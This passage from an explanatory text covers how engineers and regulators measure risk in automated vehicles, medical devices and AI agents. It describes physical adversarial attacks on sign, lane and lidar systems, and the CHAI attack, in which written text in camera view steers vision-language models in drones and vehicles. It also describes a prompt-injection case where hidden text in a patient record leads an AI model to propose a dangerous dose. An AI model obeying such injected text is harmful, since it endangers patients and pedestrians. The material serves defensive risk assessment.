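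Injury rates based on crash reports miss some of the people who are hurt. The records include cars that blocked ambulances and fire engines, but a patient whose ambulance arrives late does not appear in any crash report. The driverless rate also excludes test drivers, because they ride in supervised cars and are often hurt without a collision. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 such injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025.

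CNN collected hundreds of incidents involving Waymo vehicles, each recorded because someone complained, called the police or filmed it. Waymo told CNN that it completes more than half a million rides a week and that nearly all are uneventful. The incidents are few compared with tens of millions of rides, but CNN describes its collection as "just a snapshot". Federal and state rules do not require Waymo to track near misses fully, and a bill in Arizona that would have made companies report them failed, SFist (2026) notes. Human drivers also run red lights, and city records rarely include those violations. The incidents therefore cannot be used to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers.

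### Whether small events predict large ones

Near misses and scrapes are much more common than major injuries and deaths, so engineers could count the minor events and calculate the number of serious ones if the ratio between them were fixed. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich proposed a rule of thumb for industrial safety that there are 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury.

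In robotaxi data the small crashes are often of a different kind. Teoh and colleagues sorted all 736 valid reports, from every company, by type and by whether the crash was serious enough to tell the police about:

| Type of crash | All reports | Possibly police-reportable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing | 94 | 7 | 7% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 134 | 15 | 11% |
| Front-to-rear | 262 | 53 | 20% |
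| One car hits another's side (T-bone) | 36 | 26 | 72% |
| Head-on | 6 | 5 | 83% |

An engineer who ranked crash types by number of reports would work on backing crashes long before T-bone crashes, although T-bone crashes produced nearly four times as many reportable cases. Halving the number of backing scrapes would lower the total but hardly affect the risk of death.

The ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes also differs between human drivers and software. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has one serious crash for about every 18 with any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's own cars would have had about ten serious crashes among their 183 injury crashes, but they had three. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in how police and companies record injuries. Still, a forecast of Waymo's serious crashes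 based on its minor ones would have been about three times the actual number, and for another fleet such a forecast could be too low.

A near miss is better evidence of injury risk when it has the same cause as the injury engineers want to prevent. Entries into closed work zones are an example. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts 13 of them before the June 2026 recall. Analysts could estimate the missing P2, the chance that an entry injures someone, from how many people were in the zones and how close the cars came to them. A hard stop for a plastic bag may look just as alarming in a log, but it doesn't help analysts estimate the danger to road workers.

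### A low average and a dangerous defect

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes excludes freeways, so it is consistent with California's freeway ban. But even a defect that affects driving on ordinary streets could go undetected in the average.

A fleet's overall death rate can hide a fault such as driving past stopped school buses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and, apart from this fault, has 0.44 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 80% fewer than the 2.2 for human drivers. Its cars illegally pass 100 school buses a year, and one pass in 500 kills a child. That adds 0.2 deaths a year, or 0.1 per 100 million miles. The fleet's rate rises to 0.54, which is still 75% below the human rate, and it would take decades of driving to detect the increase. Yet the fault would kill one child every five years on average, and engineers could have found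 it in the first months by counting how often the cars failed to stop for a bus.

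## Experiments that search for dangerous failures

Engineers can create dangerous situations on purpose, in a simulator or on a closed track with a dummy in place of a pedestrian, rather than waiting for a fleet of cars to encounter them on the road. Some of these experiments search for failures that could occur in ordinary use, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian at night. In others, researchers stage an attack, for example by altering a road sign so that a car's camera system misidentifies it.

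The difference affects whether engineers can estimate likelihood. If a car hits a dummy in half of its night-time runs, they can estimate how often such cars would hit someone by multiplying that share by how often people cross in front of them at night. But if an altered sign fools the car in half of the runs, they have no comparable rate to multiply by, because the number of altered signs depends on how many people decide to make them.

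A failure in an experiment may be only a wrong output, such as failing to detect a pedestrian dummy, or a wrong action, such as failing to brake for it. The failure would have injured someone only if the car would have hit a real person in the dummy's place.

### Searching for rare crashes in simulation

Simulated driving is mostly as uneventful as real driving, so a simulator that copies ordinary traffic produces very few crashes. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a remedy called importance sampling. The simulator generates dangerous situations much more often than they occur in reality, and analysts correct for this by giving each run a weight:

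weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the simulator.

The estimated real crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000. The automated car crashes in a tenth of these cases and never crashes otherwise, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters. An engineer now sets the simulator to make half of all encounters sharp cut-ins. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The weight of each crash is

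(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000,

and the estimated rate is

50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000.

The weighted crash rate correctly estimates how often crashes would happen, while the raw rate of 5% can't be used for that. Ordinary simulation would have needed about five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If cut-ins in the city where the car will operate are ten times as common as assumed, the true crash rate there is ten times the estimate. The simulator must also include every kind of dangerous situation at least occasionally. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000, and the automated car hits it one time in 20. That adds five crashes per 100,000 encounters, but if the simulator never makes the car ahead brake hard, the estimate stays at one per 100,000.

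### A thousand to a hundred thousand times faster

Danger in traffic often comes from a combination of moves by several vehicles, and there are too many combinations for an engineer to pick the dangerous ones by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to pick them. The cars around the vehicle being tested mostly drive as people do in recordings of real traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was a real possibility, which in one comparison meant discarding 99.3% of the data.

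The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
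| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 tests with the trained traffic and once in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,000, because the crashes had very unequal weights and a few made up most of the total. The trained traffic therefore needed nearly 300 crashes to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in ordinary simulation.

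In the track tests, a real Lincoln running open-source driving software drove on a physical track among virtual vehicles. The comparison figure of 25 million drives was calculated rather than measured.

Feng and colleagues counted collisions, not just wrong outputs. They also recorded the speed difference at impact, which is useful for judging severity, but they did not estimate injuries. They varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, so their crash rate would leave out crashes caused by a camera failing in low sun, however many tests they ran. They checked the weighted rates against simulated ordinary traffic modelled on recordings. This check is good evidence that the weighting works, but it does not establish that the car would crash at that rate on a public road.

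### When the simulator is wrong

An error in the simulator can hide a real failure or produce a false one. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second starts to brake 14 metres before a pedestrian. If the simulated car brakes at 9 metres per second squared, it stops after 12.5 metres. If the real car brakes at only 7 on a damp road, it needs 16 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. The weighting cannot correct this, because the simulator has recorded a collision as a safe stop.

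Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving. Some of the work they cite found that failures in simulation carried over only partly to a physical vehicle, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Most of the 235 studies tried to make simulation more realistic, and 94% reported some kind of check. But only 61 measured more than one of the things that matter, such as what the sensors detect, how the car moves and whether it crashes. More realistic camera images are an improvement, but only weak evidence that a simulated car will crash when a real one would.

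A car can also pass a test without doing anything right. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car that merges onto a main road at constant speed, whatever the traffic. If the car is five seconds from the merge point and the nearest vehicle on the main road is ten seconds away, it will merge safely even if it cannot detect other vehicles. The test is informative only if both would reach the merge point together, so that the car must change its speed to avoid a collision. Counting passed tests without checking whether the car had to react exaggerates how safe it is.

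### Production cars and a dummy at night

Track tests avoid many of these problems because the car, the sensors and the darkness are real. The American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four production cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the results for each run. The table covers the night-time runs, five for each combination of car and dummy outfit.

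| Car | Dummy's clothing | Warned | Braked | Avoided the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | Standard | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honda Accord | High-visibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | Standard | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry | High-visibility | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | Standard | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | High-visibility | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | Standard | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 | High-visibility | 5 | 5 | 5 |

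When the dummy wore standard clothing, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. When AAA ran the same test in 2019, earlier versions of these models never braked.

The last column matters most because a car can detect the dummy and still not brake in time to avoid it. The Malibu detected the dummy in standard clothing in four runs, but braked too late in three of them and hit it, once at 35 km/h. In daylight, the Tesla warned of the dummy in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, which slowed the car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit it at about 26 km/h.

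Five runs are too few to establish that the clothing kept the Accord from reacting. If the clothing made no difference, all three runs in which the car reacted would be ones with standard clothing about 8% of the time. But IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports similar evidence from another Honda, in tests of three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h). The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs. Neither slowed at all when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, like those on many road workers' clothes. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run.

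The CR-V had earlier earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the institute's own night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. More light did not always help the car slow down. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V lost an average of 95% of its speed under weak street lighting but only 62% when the lighting was twice as bright. An analyst would probably not have predicted this without experiments, which is a good reason to test many combinations of triggering conditions.

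Failure rates from these tests are not injury rates on the road, because the driver in AAA's tests never braked and a real driver might, with or without a warning. But crash records suggest that poor performance at night matters. IIHS found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

### Altered signs and false obstacles

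Researchers have used printed stickers and posters to fool sign-recognition models since at least 2017. Some of these prints keep a model from detecting a real sign, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six such studies with physical demonstrations up to 2024. Only two of them tested the attack on a commercial car, and each used a single car model.

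*PaniCar* (2025) cites earlier attacks on other parts of driver assistance, including a 2019 investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a 2021 study of lane-centring software and a 2022 study that used printed advertisements. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), researchers showed images to two commercial systems for a few milliseconds. The Mobileye 630, a warning device, issued false notifications. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of a road, which could have injured someone if another car had been close behind.

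Tests of lane markings often measure only the model's output. *Beyond the Glow* reports that luminescent markers made lane-detection models fail about a third of the time in the best case and every time in the worst. The researchers confirmed the risk with a device running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. For someone to be injured, the car would also have to follow the false lane into danger without the driver intervening.

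### Four production cars and 28 failed attacks

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They put altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.7%. In the original studies, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% against models they weren't designed for.

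One reason for the gap is that the attackers could not inspect the cars' software, so they had to design the stickers using publicly available models and hope that the cars' own models would make the same mistakes.

Another is that a whole car has more than one chance to detect a sign. The researchers showed a sign to each car for as little as one second and then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the four cars remembered the sign until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments, and the attack works at each with an independent probability of 90%, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

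0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

A false sign is easier, because the car has to detect it only once. Even if the car detects it with a probability of only 10% at each moment, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

By this reasoning, Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a car with such a memory, even if the attacker knew the model.

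Memory does not explain their own road results very well, however. The only car the attacks fooled remembered signs, and the one car without this memory resisted every attack. The mismatch between public models and the cars' own models is therefore probably the more important reason in these tests.

The low speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, which gives it far fewer chances to detect the sign. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence that an attack never works, because an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three times in one case out of 20.

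All of these results concern the sign display on the dashboard, so the successful attacks showed only that the display could be wrong. Drivers could still see the stop sign and were responsible for obeying it. The same error would be more dangerous in a driverless car that relied on the camera alone.

*RACF* (2026) includes the braking, but on a small model car driving around an indoor map. The attack's success depended mainly on how much of the stop sign the patch covered, and the paper treats coverage of 90% or more as a strong attack. People would also struggle to recognise a sign that is 90% covered, so a car that misses it does not show a weakness that human drivers lack.

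Attacks sometimes succeed at least as often in physical tests as in model tests. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack on software that works out a car's position from laser scans, and reports highly consistent effects on a recorded data set, in driving software and in a physical environment. The paper concludes that manufacturers should not rely on simulation alone, which is sensible advice, although simulation predicted reality well in this case. The position error caused by the attack becomes dangerous only if the car's other sensors and its planning software fail to compensate.

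### Following an attack as far as a collision

In simulation, researchers can carry an attack through to a crash without endangering anyone. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) studies cars that exchange radio messages about their position and speed. In one simulated encounter, a stationary vehicle sent a false speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it at 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h). The log records the false message, the command it led to and the resulting collision.

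The tests with false speed and acceleration data produced 105 collisions in total, compared with 66 in the same traffic without attacks. The researchers could link only 17 collisions to the false speed reports, fewer than half of the 39 extra ones. The rest of the extra collisions may have been caused indirectly, for example by a change in the order of vehicles at a junction. Because 66 collisions happened even without an attack, neither total should be read as a forecast for real roads.

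Many attacks never affect a car's braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulates cars that share sensor data, one of which sends false data. In one case, the false data made a real car falsely appear to cut in, and the attacked car braked to 18 km/h. In another, the attacked car's software accepted a false cut-in as real, but the other car was too far ahead for the planning software to treat it as a threat. The attacked car kept its speed of 23 km/h, and only the planned safety margin prevented a wrong action. The paper concludes that the attack makes unsafe outcomes more frequent but does not guarantee them.

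Timing limits other attacks. In *PHANTOM* (2025), a distorted picture deceives a simulated car travelling at 20 to 50 mph, but the attack reaches full strength only 6 to 8 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph that starts braking as hard as it can 8 metres from the picture is still moving at about 16 mph when it reaches it. Since there is no real obstacle, the hard braking is dangerous only if another vehicle is close behind. Engineers should therefore rate the severity of a rear-end collision, whose likelihood depends on how closely people follow.

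Drivers and backup systems can also stop an attack. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* included driver reactions and automatic emergency braking in its experiments, which highlight the role of both in safety. The paper's attack caused hazards 142.9 times as often as simpler attacks did. That ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous the attack is, because it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 14% or from 0.5% to 71%.

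Experiments that test attacks can also uncover failures that occur without one. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that openpilot was highly vulnerable to altered images. It also found that openpilot controlled speed unsafely and aggressively when nobody was attacking it. The second problem may be more urgent because every user is exposed to it.

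### Doctors as a safeguard

In medicine, a doctor often reviews an AI program's output before anyone acts on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program misses 20 cancers in a set of scans. Doctors who read the scans without the program would find 18 of the 20, but doctors who see its answer first find only 12. Testing the program alone would show 20 errors, while testing it with doctors would show eight patients sent home with an untreated cancer, six more than without the program.

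To measure how often doctors catch a program's errors, researchers have to include wrong answers on purpose and compare the doctors' decisions with and without them. The doctors must not know which answers are wrong, or how many. If a third of the answers are wrong, doctors will soon become suspicious and check each one, which they might not do in a hospital where the program errs once a month. The test would then overstate how many errors they catch at work.

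### Robots that follow language

Some robots and vehicles now use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and choose what the machine should do. Vision-language-action models also produce the movements themselves. Such models may treat words in front of the camera as instructions. The technology news site The Decoder reports on CHAI, an attack by Burbano and colleagues that exploits this weakness. It succeeded 95.5% of the time against CloudTrack, a system that lets drones follow objects. In one case, a drone looking for a police car chose a civilian car with a false police label.

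In a driving test, the model normally braked for pedestrians, but it began a turn towards them when a written instruction to turn was in view. The researchers concluded that it could still recognise the pedestrians. Better pedestrian detection would not prevent this failure, because the error was in the model's decision. The researchers also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle.

The 95.5% figure is for the drone, and following the wrong car does not injure anyone by itself. The turn towards pedestrians is much more dangerous, but it would injure someone only if the vehicle completed it, no separate braking system intervened and the pedestrians could not get away. People can also bypass the safeguards meant to make a robot's language model refuse dangerous commands.

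The failure rate that a tester reports for a robot depends heavily on whether the tester counts dangerous plans, the actions that follow or harmful contacts. Suppose a tester gives a kitchen robot 200 difficult instructions (again with invented numbers). The model produces a dangerous plan for 40 of them. The arm starts to carry out ten of these plans, because the others are physically impossible or a separate controller blocks them. In two cases, the arm hits a dummy harder than the contact limits for people allow. The failure rate is 20% for plans, 5% for actions and 1% for contacts that could injure someone.

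Even the 1% doesn't measure how likely dangerous contact is in ordinary use, because the tester chose the instructions to cause trouble. If ordinary users give such instructions once in 1,000 requests, the expected rate falls to one dangerous contact in 100,000 requests. This correction doesn't apply to instructions that someone gives in order to hurt a person.

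## Ranking red-team findings by severity and exploitability

The failure rate in a red team's tests doesn't show how often a failure will happen in use, and its frequency on the road can understate the risk if an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain pattern of cracks and old paint makes a car's software steer into the next lane four times out of five. If cars meet the pattern by chance once in a million trips, a fleet that makes ten million trips a year will have about eight such failures a year. If someone paints the pattern on a street that 500 of these cars use every day, the same software will fail about 400 times a day.

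The FDA describes a similar problem with ordinary software bugs in its February 2026 guidance on the security of new medical devices. A manufacturer may reasonably accept a bug that a nurse sets off by accident now and then, but an attacker who finds the same bug may be able to trigger it continuously. The FDA concludes that manufacturers can't estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, and tells them to assess exploitability instead.

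An attack's exploitability can differ from its probability, because an easy attack will stay rare if nobody has a reason to carry it out, while a determined enemy may attempt a difficult one. Security analysts accept this gap because they can test how much skill and access an attack takes but can only guess how many people will try it.

### The FDA's method for devices on the market

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) describes a method for ranking flaws found after a device has gone on sale. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law.

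The manufacturer first rates how exploitable the flaw is. If it has no data on probability, it may assume a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one, as device makers do for other hazards. The FDA suggests using a scoring tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) instead. This is sensible because a team that gave every flaw a probability of one could rank its findings only by severity.

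Next, the manufacturer rates the severity of the injury that a successful attack could cause, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Device makers can use the same scale for other hazards. Theft of medical records does not count as harm to a patient, although other laws may require the manufacturer to prevent it.

The manufacturer then places the flaw on a matrix of exploitability against severity and decides whether the risk is "controlled" (acceptable) or "uncontrolled" (unacceptable), taking existing safeguards into account. The FDA concedes that some flaws will fall between the two, but it still wants a decision one way or the other. It leaves the exact boundary to the manufacturer. Its examples give some idea of where it would draw the line:

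| Flaw | Fact that settles the decision | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open, unused communication port | The device's design prevents anyone from installing unauthorised software remotely | Controlled |
| Open, unused communication port | Nothing prevents an intruder from installing such software | Uncontrolled |
| Wrong database setting in a blood-chemistry analyser | An intruder could read patients' data but not change it | Controlled |
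| Fixed password in an implant such as a pacemaker | A stranger could reprogram the implant and kill the patient | Uncontrolled |

The two port examples show why a team can't rank a flaw by its type alone. In the pacemaker example, the FDA rates exploitability as only moderate and assumes that the manufacturer knows of no attack, but the possibility of death is enough to make the risk uncontrolled.

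If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can repair the flaw in a routine update and generally does not have to report the change. If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should reduce it to an acceptable level as quickly as possible, inform users and report the flaw to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce this reporting duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no death or serious adverse event associated with the flaw.
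- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim safeguards and draws up a repair plan.
- Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix.
- It actively takes part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats, and passes on its messages to customers.

Manufacturers therefore have to meet the 30-day and 60-day deadlines to avoid filing a report, although the FDA wants quick repairs in any case. A manufacturer that leaves a risk uncontrolled may be breaking the law. Disconnecting the device from the hospital network can control the risk until the device is repaired. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device and sends out a patch within 60, because hospitals can't keep it disconnected in the long term.

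### What the 2026 guidance asks of a red team

The February 2026 guidance covers the evidence that manufacturers submit before a device goes on sale. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the FDA replaced references to its old quality-system rules with references to the new ones. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management* (2026) notes that the agency issued it as a type of guidance meant for minor changes and clarifications. Most of the requests are therefore not new.

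The FDA wants a security risk assessment alongside the usual safety assessment, and an explanation of how risks pass from one to the other. Manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network, and should design out any flaw on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

For a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the device, the FDA wants to know:

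- how independent and expert the testers were,
- what they tested, for how long and by what methods, and
- what they found.

If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report, assess every finding, and justify any decision to postpone or reject a repair. A clean result from two days of testing by the engineers who built a pump is much weaker evidence than one from two months of testing by outsiders.

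The FDA also asks how the manufacturer would prevent or respond to an attack that harms many patients at once. In its example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together, and the hospital does not have enough staff to watch every patient. The severity scale would not capture the number of patients harmed, because its top class is death, regardless of how many patients die.

Federal law requires manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to fix "known unacceptable" vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule. They must fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that schedule. How a manufacturer classifies a finding can therefore determine whether patients wait weeks or months for a fix.

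### CVSS and the missing patient

CVSS gives a security flaw a score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains it. The base score in version 3.0, which the FDA's 2016 guidance cites, combines the ease of the attack with its effect on the system. If the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the formulas are:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

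impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. The attack vector is the attacker's route, such as the internet or physical contact. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (someone can read data), integrity (someone can change it) and availability (someone can block access to it). Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.

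Suppose an attacker near a patient can alter the dose on an insulin pump by radio, but the attack is complex. The exploitability is

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62,

and the impact, with a high loss of integrity only, is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The score is 5.3, or medium. Now suppose a simple attack over the internet lets someone copy a clinic's appointment records. The impact is again 3.60, but the exploitability is 3.89, so the score is 7.5, or high. A team that worked down the list by score would protect the appointments before the patient's life.

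The CVSS formula treats the two losses as equal because it has no term for injury. An attack that changes the dose on an insulin pump can get the same score as one that changes the reading on a thermometer. FIRST designed CVSS for office computer systems, where this is less of a problem.

The FDA's list of factors for assessing exploitability includes losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are consequences of an attack and don't make it easier. A team that uses the full CVSS score for exploitability in the FDA's matrix and then rates patient harm separately will count some consequences twice. It would be better to use only the CVSS exploitability subscore, which is 1.62 out of a possible 3.89 for the pump flaw.

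### MITRE's questions for medical devices

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, wrote a set of questions to help device makers use CVSS. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) recommends answering them as a group whose members between them understand security, the device's engineering, the possible injuries, how hospitals use the device and how it connects to other systems.

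For the attack vector, the group answers questions such as whether the attacker can use a network, whether the connection is wireless and whether its range is more than about ten feet. If nobody knows an answer, the group uses the value that gives the highest score. Other questions cover what an attacker could do to different kinds of data and functions. An answer that suggests a patient could be hurt raises a flag, which means the group may need to do a separate hazard analysis.

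The questions make a team less likely to overlook an injury. However, the flag does not change the score, which still comes from the CVSS 3.0 formula and does not measure how bad the injury would be.

MITRE tried the questions with four manufacturers of devices such as insulin pumps, implants and dialysis machines. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes the results for seven real flaws and seven theoretical ones. It compares the old and new scores of six real flaws. Three stayed in the same class (low, medium, high or critical), two dropped a class, and one rose from 5.3 to 8.0.

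The first flaw to rise had the same ratings as the pump in the example above. The manufacturer's team had concentrated on what an outside researcher claimed to have achieved, and the questions led them to consider other effects that only the manufacturer knew about. Outsiders may demonstrate only part of what a flaw allows, which is a good reason to have engineers re-examine a red team's finding.

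The manufacturers' teams thought the new scores were more accurate in every case. But they were judging their own work, they had already discussed most of the flaws, and nobody compared the scores with actual injuries. In the three cases where two teams from the same company scored a flaw independently, they put it in the same class. Three cases are too few to show how well raters agree in general, especially since security agencies often disagree about CVSS ratings. The pilots give reasonable evidence that the questions help a team think, but the evidence that they rank dangers correctly is weak.

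The FDA has nevertheless qualified the questions as a tool for assessing flaws in devices already on the market. It requires anyone who publishes a score from them to include the individual ratings, so readers can see whether a score of 7.5 reflects an easy attack or a serious effect.

### Safety in CVSS 4 and a score for AI agents

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023 and added human safety in two places. A manufacturer can label a flaw's safety effect "negligible" or "present", but this label does not change the score. Someone assessing the flaw for a particular setting, such as a hospital, can also rate its effect on integrity or availability beyond the vulnerable system as "safety" if the attack could cause serious injury or worse. That rating can raise the score.

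This corrects the most obvious omission in version 3.0, but only with a yes or no, so a broken leg and the deaths of ten patients both count as "safety". Version 4.0 also has an optional label for whether an attacker can automate the attack against many targets. It does not affect the score either, although automation matters a great deal for a fleet of cars or pumps. The FDA's qualification of MITRE's questions covers CVSS 3.0, so a manufacturer cannot assume that it extends to version 4.0.

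Many attacks on AI don't fit the categories in either version. For example, a road marking can mislead a car's camera without a network, a login or physical contact with the car. Under MITRE's questions, which are for medical devices, the attack vector would be "local", a value meant for someone with access to the machine's own system.

In 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published a draft of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. The system rates ten features of an agent, such as its autonomy, tool use and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. Version 0.5 averages the total with the flaw's base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), then adjusts the result for how far attackers have already exploited the flaw.

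Averaging can make a dangerous flaw look mild. Suppose a flaw in an insulin pump has a CVSS score of 9.0. The pump's model does one fixed task and scores 2 out of 10 for agent features, so before the final adjustment its AIVSS score is

(9.0 + 2) / 2 = 5.5.

An office assistant with the same CVSS score and 8 points for agent features would also get 8.5, although it cannot inject anyone with insulin. The features are a useful checklist for finding ways an agent could do damage, but they do not measure injury. AIVSS is also at a much earlier stage than CVSS, which government agencies and device makers already use to describe real flaws. A company would do better to use AIVSS as a supplement than as its method for ranking physical dangers.

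### Attack feasibility in cars

ISO and SAE International, an engineering association, published ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, in 2021. One of its methods rates an attack by five obstacles. An annex gives example points for each obstacle, and more points mean a harder attack.

| Obstacle | Lowest | | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A day: 0 | A week: 1 | A month: 4 | Six months: 17 | Longer: 19 |
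| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 | – |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 | Strictly confidential: 11 | – |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 | – |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke tools: 9 | – |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analyst then combines feasibility with impact. For safety, the impact classes follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, so "severe" covers life-threatening and fatal injuries. The standard also rates financial, operational and privacy impacts, but keeps them separate from safety. Its example matrix gives a risk value from 1 to 5:

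| Safety impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike CVSS, this method puts injury into the rank directly, and the five obstacles suit attacks on cameras as well as attacks on networks. Its weakness is how much can depend on a single estimate. Suppose an expert using public information and standard equipment needs six months to design a road marking that misleads a car, and access to the road is easy. The total is

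17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24,

which is low feasibility. If another analyst thinks a month would be enough, the total falls to 11, and the feasibility jumps to high without passing through medium.

The points can also go out of date suddenly. Once someone publishes the design, a layman can copy it in a day, so the total drops from 24 to 1 and the risk value rises from 3 to 5, even though the car's software hasn't changed.

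### Four findings in one list

Suppose a safety team must rank four findings. The first three are attacks, and the last is a performance limitation. All the numbers are invented.

- **Pump.** A remote flaw lets an attacker change the dose on insulin pumps in several hospitals. An expert with some restricted information could prepare the attack in a month. It would reach 500 patients before staff disconnected the pumps, and one patient in 50 would die.
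- **Road marking.** The marking from the previous example shifts a car towards oncoming traffic. A thousand vulnerable cars pass before a road crew removes it, and 20 of them leave their lane. Drivers correct 19 of the 20, and the remaining car has a one in ten chance of killing someone.
- **Patient record.** Someone hides misleading text in a message that a hospital adds to a patient's record. An AI assistant reads the text and proposes a dangerous dose, which a clinician must accept. A person with moderate skill could write the text in a week. Clinicians accept one such dose in 20, and one in ten of those kills the patient.
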